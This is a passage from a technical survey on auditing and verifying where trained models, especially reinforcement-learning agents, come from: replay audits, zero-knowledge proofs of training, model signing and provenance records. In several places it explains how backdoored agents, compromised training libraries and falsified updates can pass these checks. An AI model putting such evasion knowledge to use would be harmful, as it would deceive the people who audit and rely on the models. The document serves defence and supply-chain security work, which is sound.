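1. Before each update, a recording program on the trainer's machine stores a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the training data and the optimiser's state.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
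3. Only then does a random draw decide whether to check the update. In the main tests, the chance was 1%.
4. If the draw selects the update, the program repeats it and compares the results.
5. The program signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

The program calculates the fingerprint from the model's weights, without running the model on test inputs, although Liu and Sharma call the fingerprint behavioural. It multiplies each group of weights by a fixed matrix to reduce them to a much shorter list of numbers, then hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, and the published model must match a fingerprint in the certificate. Anyone who changes the weights between updates or after training would therefore have to preserve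 the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried to do this by optimisation but could not meaningfully change the model's behaviour without detection.

They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main tests on several GPUs, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected undeclared training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for an attack.

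A single false update is harder to catch. If the trainer falsifies $m$ updates and each has a 1% chance of a replay, the chance of checking at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^m.$$

The chance of detection is 1% for one altered update, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. An attacker who disguises an alteration as one ordinary update would therefore usually escape detection, unless the system checks more often.

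The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or modify the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code. Obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof, and a determined trainer has plenty of time to study the program. Liu and Sharma also describe a cryptographic alternative, but chose obfuscation because it is faster.

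### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement might be that running a particular program on a particular hidden dataset produced these weights. The verifier does not have to repeat the training or trust the trainer's machine. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such a proof keeps the data and model private, but not the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know what is being proved.

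The trainer makes the proof by translating every calculation into equations that a cryptographic program can check. This is awkward for common neural-network operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a method for ReLU and a way to combine proofs for different layers and training steps.

The time needed per training update varies widely between systems. Liu and Sharma quote less than a second for zkDL on a network with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite another system that needed 22 minutes for one update of the image network VGG-11, with a batch of only 16 images. At that speed, 10,000 updates would take about five months.

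The racing agent is small enough that proving its training was done correctly is conceivable. If training used each of the 4 million steps of experience ten times, in batches of 128, there would be 312,500 updates. At one second per update, the proofs would take about 3.6 days, which might be acceptable for an important agent. But these proofs would cover only the updates to the network. The trainer would also have to prove that the simulator produced the experience, which could mean translating a whole physics engine or game into equations.

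Verifying the training of large language models remains difficult, so researchers often start with fine-tuning that changes only a small set of additional weights. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is meant to catch a trainer who uses forbidden examples, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a trainer can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run.

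The same source describes another kind of proof that requires much less computation, and the amount does not depend on the number of training steps. It certifies that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs that an auditor chooses. It could confirm an agent's reported return, but it would not show where the weights came from.

### Applying audits to agents

Researchers have mostly tested these audits on image classifiers and language models. Jia and colleagues used image classifiers, Srivastava and colleagues used one image network and one language model, and Liu and Sharma used language models. None of these experiments audited a reinforcement-learning agent.

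The main additional difficulty is that an agent generates its training data during training. An auditor could ask the trainer to log every observation, action and reward, and could then repeat the updates using this log. This would show that the logged experience produced the weights, but the trainer could have invented some of that experience, including examples of a trigger. The auditor therefore also has to run the simulator and check that it produces the same log.

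To restart a segment, the auditor needs more than the weights:

- the optimiser's internal state and the observation-normalisation statistics
- the exact state of every simulator, including unfinished episodes
- the current state of every random-number generator, since the original seed only fixes where the sequence begins
- any stored experience that later updates will use.

The stored experience can be large. Deep Q-learning typically stores the last million steps. If each step adds an image of 84 by 84 pixels at one byte per pixel, this takes about 7 GB, and 100 complete checkpoints would need 700 GB. PPO is easier to audit because it discards its experience after a few updates, so the trainer can save a checkpoint when the store is empty. Some simulators cannot save their exact state. The trainer could then restart every episode at each checkpoint, though this would slightly change the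 training.

These records also have to exist before the audit. The racing agent's repository has the final weights and a seed, but no series of intermediate checkpoints, so no one can apply proof-of-learning to it now. The same is probably true of most downloadable agents today.

### Why an honest audit can pass a compromised library

Repeating a run with a compromised library repeats the backdoor, as with TrojanentRL. An audit only compares the training with a declared procedure, which includes the library, so every segment will match. A zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation would also be valid.

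Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about bias. Their audit establishes exactly what went into the model, but someone still has to judge whether it is harmful.

An auditor is more likely to notice a compromised library if they install the libraries and simulator from an independent, trusted source. The replay will then diverge at the first segment where the compromised library changed something, if the rest of the calculation is exact. If the audit allows a tolerance, a small change may go unnoticed. Comparing the hash of the trainer's library with that of a trusted copy is easier, and a signed training statement can make this possible by listing the exact files the trainer used.

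## Hashes, signatures and provenance records in practice

Checking a hash or signature takes seconds for an agent of a few megabytes, while repeating a training run can take days. These checks can show whether the agent's files have changed and who vouches for them, and some provenance records also describe how the publisher made them. The checks do not run the agent, so they do not directly test its behaviour.

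### From a hash to a signed statement

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. An attacker who wanted a different file with the same hash would need about $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ attempts. A match therefore means the user has the same file as whoever calculated the published hash, but the user still needs to know who that was.

A hash beside the download link can reveal transmission errors. It can also reveal that an attacker has replaced the file, provided the attacker could not edit the page too. Such an attack was possible when the Caffe collection's weights were on other servers. Someone who has taken over the publisher's account can change both the file and the hash.

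When a hash comes from an independent channel, such as the publisher's own website or a printed paper, an attacker has to tamper with that channel too, but the hash still covers only one file.

Pinning a download to a specific revision protects users against later changes to the repository, but it does not show that the files in that revision were good.

A digital signature also identifies the signer, who creates it from the contents using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign a commit, which is a saved change to the repository. The signature covers the whole snapshot because Git represents even large files by their hashes. Hugging Face warns that a signature shows where a file came from but doesn't establish that the file is safe.

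*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (discussed below) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website to determine which commit signatures were valid. This check gives little protection if an attacker controls the website.

A signature over the whole model folder is a separate file that users can check without the repository, even after copying the folder to a robot. An attestation, a signed statement about how someone produced a file, can also link the weights to their code and settings.

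### Signing a folder step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable software on 4 April. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a standard.

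Suppose an agent's folder contains `agent.zip` (the weights), `config.yml` (the settings), `vec_normalize.pkl` (the normalisation statistics) and `play.py` (code that runs the agent). Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The program hashes every file and lists the results:

$$M = \{(\text{agent.zip}, h_1),\ (\text{config.yml}, h_2),\ (\text{vec\_normalize.pkl}, h_3),\ (\text{play.py}, h_4)\}.$$

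2. It writes this list, called the manifest, as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
3. It signs the statement with the publisher's private key and puts the statement and signature in one envelope.
4. It adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate that links the public key to an identity, and saves everything in a separate file, normally `model.sig`. The four original files stay as they are.
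5. Before loading the agent, the user's program checks the signature on the list. It then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the list.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the last step with a language model. After someone deletes `config.json`, verification fails even though the weights are intact. For the hopping robot, the same check would produce an error message if the normalisation statistics were missing, so the fault would not go unnoticed.

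Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a manifest, which specifies which files belong together. Red Hat points out that with separate signatures, users could mix files that are validly signed but do not belong together, such as the weights from one release and the statistics from the next.

Signing only the weights is weaker still. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when the signature leaves out templates and auxiliary files, which people often edit after signing. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack. The wrapper settings in an agent's folder need the same protection.

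Checking a pickle file after loading it is too late, because loading it can run code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying right after the download and, ideally, again immediately before loading.

A perfect match covers only the files in the folder, not Stable-Baselines3, PyTorch or the simulator, which the user installs separately. An attacker could also replace the current release with an older one that has a known flaw, and the older release's signature would still be valid.

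### Short-lived keys and a public log

Publishers have traditionally kept one private signing key for years. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, offers an alternative, which its *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends as the default for models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the publisher stores proof of the entry in the bundle.

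Users can check the signature years later because the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The log is a tree of hashes, so proving that it contains a particular entry takes only about 30 hashes, even with a billion entries.

A publisher who checks the log can also find entries for models that a thief signed in the publisher's name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a later version of the software, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The log does not prevent this misuse, and anyone who takes over the publisher's login account can still sign models.

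The signing identity can also be an automated process instead of a person. On GitHub, for example, it specifies the repository, workflow file and branch used for the signing. This links the model to a code repository but does not prove that the code in it trained the model.

A publisher can sign models with a long-lived key without a login service or a public log of signatures. But anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models for as long as users accept the key, and without a log the publisher may never find out. Users also need a reliable way to get the genuine public key. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the server of NGC, its model catalogue. Someone who controlled that server could replace the models, signatures and certificate together, so it is safer to use a copy of the certificate saved earlier or obtained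 from another source.

IBM has used both approaches for its Granite language models. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, versions up to 4.2 have Sigstore signatures under an IBM email address, while later ones use a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. DigiCert certifies many organisations, so users must also compare the certificate's fingerprint with the one on IBM's page.

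### Four attacks on the same folder

Suppose the publisher of the four-file folder keeps the signing key away from the repository account. In the first attack, a thief with the account's password replaces `agent.zip` with a backdoored version. In the second, the thief leaves the weights alone and edits `config.yml` so that each action lasts four frames instead of two. In the third, a stranger uploads a backdoored copy under a similar account name and signs it with their own key. In the fourth, the real publisher plants a backdoor and signs the result.

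| Check | Swapped weights | Edited settings | Look-alike account | Publisher's own backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights on the download page | Missed, because the thief changes the hash too | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash of the weights from the publisher's website | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Revision pinned before the attack | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided, if the user pinned the real repository | Missed |
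| Signed commit | Caught, unless the thief adds a key to the account | Caught, with the same exception | Missed | Missed |
| Signature over the whole folder | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the user knows the real signer | Missed |

A look-alike account is dangerous because its signature is mathematically valid. The user has to tell the verification program which identity to expect, and if they copy that identity from the impostor's page, verification will succeed. The user needs to get the expected identity from somewhere else, such as the publisher's website or an earlier release.

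A backdoor inserted by the publisher passes every hash and signature check because the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them. The backdoored xz release archives had genuine signatures because the attacker was a maintainer and signed them.

Automatic signing can weaken the result for the first two attacks. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This provides signatures even for publishers who would never install a signing program, but a thief logged in as the publisher would also get a valid signature.

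CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature alone would not reveal an earlier alteration.

### Connecting weights to code and settings

A signature over the folder shows that the publisher released the weights and `config.yml` together, but not that those settings produced the weights. A publisher could train with one file and sign another, by mistake or on purpose.

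Build provenance is meant to fill this gap. Google (2023) argued that developers can treat training as a kind of software build, which turns inputs into an output that others use. SLSA, the supply-chain specification introduced earlier, has a provenance format with fields that suit an agent fairly well:

- `subject` identifies the output, here the hashes of the weights and the normalisation statistics.
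- `externalParameters` can hold the training command, the seed and the hash of the settings file.
- `resolvedDependencies` can hold the exact code commit and the hashes of the libraries, the simulator and any earlier checkpoint.
- `builder` identifies the platform that ran the training.

One signature over all four fields binds the weights to a commit and a settings file. How much this proves depends on who filled in the fields. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

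| Level | Requirement | What it would mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An ordinary upload with a model card |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned | The training script writes the record, and the publisher can easily forge it |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | A user can detect changes to the weights after training |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Even the publisher's own training code should be unable to forge the record |

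Someone who trains on their own computer can reach only Level 1. If a publisher trained a model on a Level 2 platform and then altered the weights with InfrectroRL, their hash would no longer match the platform's record. A user who insisted on seeing that record could detect the alteration, which the publisher's own signature would not reveal.

A provenance record would not stop a compromised library, such as the one in TrojanentRL, from planting a backdoor. The record can include the library's hash for an auditor to check, but its list of dependencies does not have to be complete, even at Level 3.

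In May 2026, attackers got their own code into the release process of a popular group of JavaScript packages and published malicious versions with valid provenance. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the records correctly identified the repository and workflow. Some reports described the packages as having Level 3 provenance, but the platform provided only Level 2, so one build could affect another and the attackers could reach the signing credentials. The isolation required at Level 3 would have blocked this route, but it would not have helped if the malicious code had been in the intended source.

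CoSAI divides signed claims about models into three types. An integrity claim identifies the files, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs, and a property claim covers a property such as a test score. For example, the racing agent's publisher could sign the agent's stated score. Others could then not change it unnoticed, and the publisher would be answerable for it, but someone would still have to run the agent to check whether it is true.

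The three types also explain CoSAI's maturity levels. Organisations start by signing files, then link the signatures of related models, and finally sign detailed records that a program can check against a policy. A company could, for example, refuse any agent without a recorded code commit. OMS currently covers the first level. Its format can hold other claims, but according to Sigstore's documentation, including model-card information is still only planned. Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA provenance for models on GitHub or Google's cloud.

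An AI bill of materials can also list the code commit and the hash of the settings file. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six main areas for such a document: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. But a bill of materials is only a description, and anyone can write one after the fact. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the document to protect it from later changes, but the signature does not show that its contents are true.

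### When users run a converted model

People often convert a model before using it, for example to make it fit on a small computer. A signature on the original does not cover the new file. If the person who converted the model signs the new file, users know who that person is but not whether the conversion was faithful.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this problem for language models in the GGUF format, which are usually quantized, meaning that each weight takes up fewer bits than in the original. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no suitable file. They then asked whether an outsider could use the recorded information to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bits.

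None of the 198 repositories recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for this information. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, and 19 model cards named the release of the conversion program.

The result reflects missing records more than inherent difficulty. In a trial with four repositories, the model cards did not contain enough information to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Liu and Tsai then supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, also supplied the precision used for each group of weights. With this information, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight matched on ARM processors.

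They recommend that whoever converts a model sign a statement containing the hash of the original weights, the conversion settings, any calibration data and the build environment. Someone else can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This takes much less computation than repeating the training, and the method would work equally well for an agent converted to run on a robot. The check would not reveal a backdoor already in the original weights.

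### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt the new format. It has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, shortly before the software's first stable release. IBM followed with Granite 4.0, released in early October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face are signed. IBM still calls model signing an experimental feature, and the October 2025 version of the signing software was officially classed as alpha.

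These are individual publishers, and there appears to be no recent count of signed models across Hugging Face. The best available measurement predates OMS and covers signed commits rather than signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 100,000 model repositories that changed in 2023 and had at least five commits. Of their 2.02 million commits, about 1,240 had signatures, and Hugging Face recognised only 296 of these as valid, or about one in 6,800 of all commits.

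The invalid signatures are not necessarily forgeries, because a publisher might have signed with a key they never registered with Hugging Face. The researchers asked the company for access to the public keys so they could investigate, but it declined.

Signing is more common in ordinary software development. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code commits. Some of these signatures are automatic, because GitHub signs changes made on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded these changes and those made by bots, and found correct signatures on 9.65% of the remaining commits in the projects it studied.

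Requiring signatures seems to increase signing more than news of attacks does. In 2023, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a Java package registry that requires signatures, had them, although only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks to date, had no discernible effect on signing in the registries studied. Getting publishers to sign once may also lead them to keep signing. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signature was about 40 times as likely as the average package to have signatures on later releases, although publishers who sign once may simply care more about security.

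The main collections of reinforcement-learning agents do not appear to sign their models. The racing agent's repository, on Stable-Baselines3's official account, has no separate signature file. The library's standard upload function has no signing step, and its download function does not check for a signature. Users of most public agents can therefore pin a revision and record the hashes, but they have no publisher's signature to verify.

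### Government guidance

Governments have started to ask for better records. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain, in addition to the usual list for software. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

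In July 2026, US agencies and partners in several other countries issued CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces US guidance from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the new guidance also applies to open-source and AI software. Organisations that develop or buy software should produce SBOMs and request them from suppliers.

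The G7 guidance is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they used or modified other parties' pretrained systems, so a company that puts a downloaded policy into such a product would need some record of the policy's origin. The Act does not prescribe a signature format, and it is unlikely to affect a hobbyist who uploads a racing agent.

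### Testing whether one model descends from another

Without a signature or provenance record, a user can still look for evidence of a model's origin in its weights. Altering or further training a copy of a model changes its hash, but the copy's weights may still be much closer to the original's than an independently trained model's would be.

A statistical test can measure how surprising the similarity is. Because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, a copy of model $A$ with shuffled neurons is just as likely to resemble model $B$ as $A$ itself is, provided that $A$ started from its own random weights. The analyst calculates a similarity score $\phi(A, B)$, shuffles $A$ in $T$ different ways to get $A_1, \dots, A_T$, and computes

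$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies with } \phi(A_t, B) \ge \phi(A, B)}{1 + T}.$$

If none of 999 shuffled copies of $A$ is as similar to $B$ as $A$ itself, then $p = 0.001$, which is strong evidence that the models are related.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs of 21 public language models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could hide a model's origin from a simple comparison by shuffling its neurons, so the paper also presents a test that first matches neurons with similar activity, although this test does not give exact probabilities.

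*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test checks whether the two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models, so it does not need the weights. On collections totalling over 600 language models, 90–95% of the models it identified as derived really were, and it found 80–90% of all derived models.

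Neither paper tested reinforcement-learning agents, and these could cause extra false alarms. Two good Pong agents often choose the same action because it is the best one, so a comparison of outputs would need a baseline of unrelated agents for the same game. A comparison of weights may report a relationship even when neither developer copied the other, because two people who use the same library, network and seed can start from identical random weights.

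A positive result also does not show which model came first or whether either is clean. An agent altered with InfrectroRL descends from the original, so it should pass a test of descent. The test is more useful after someone has found a backdoor in one agent, because it can help identify other uploads that may have inherited it.
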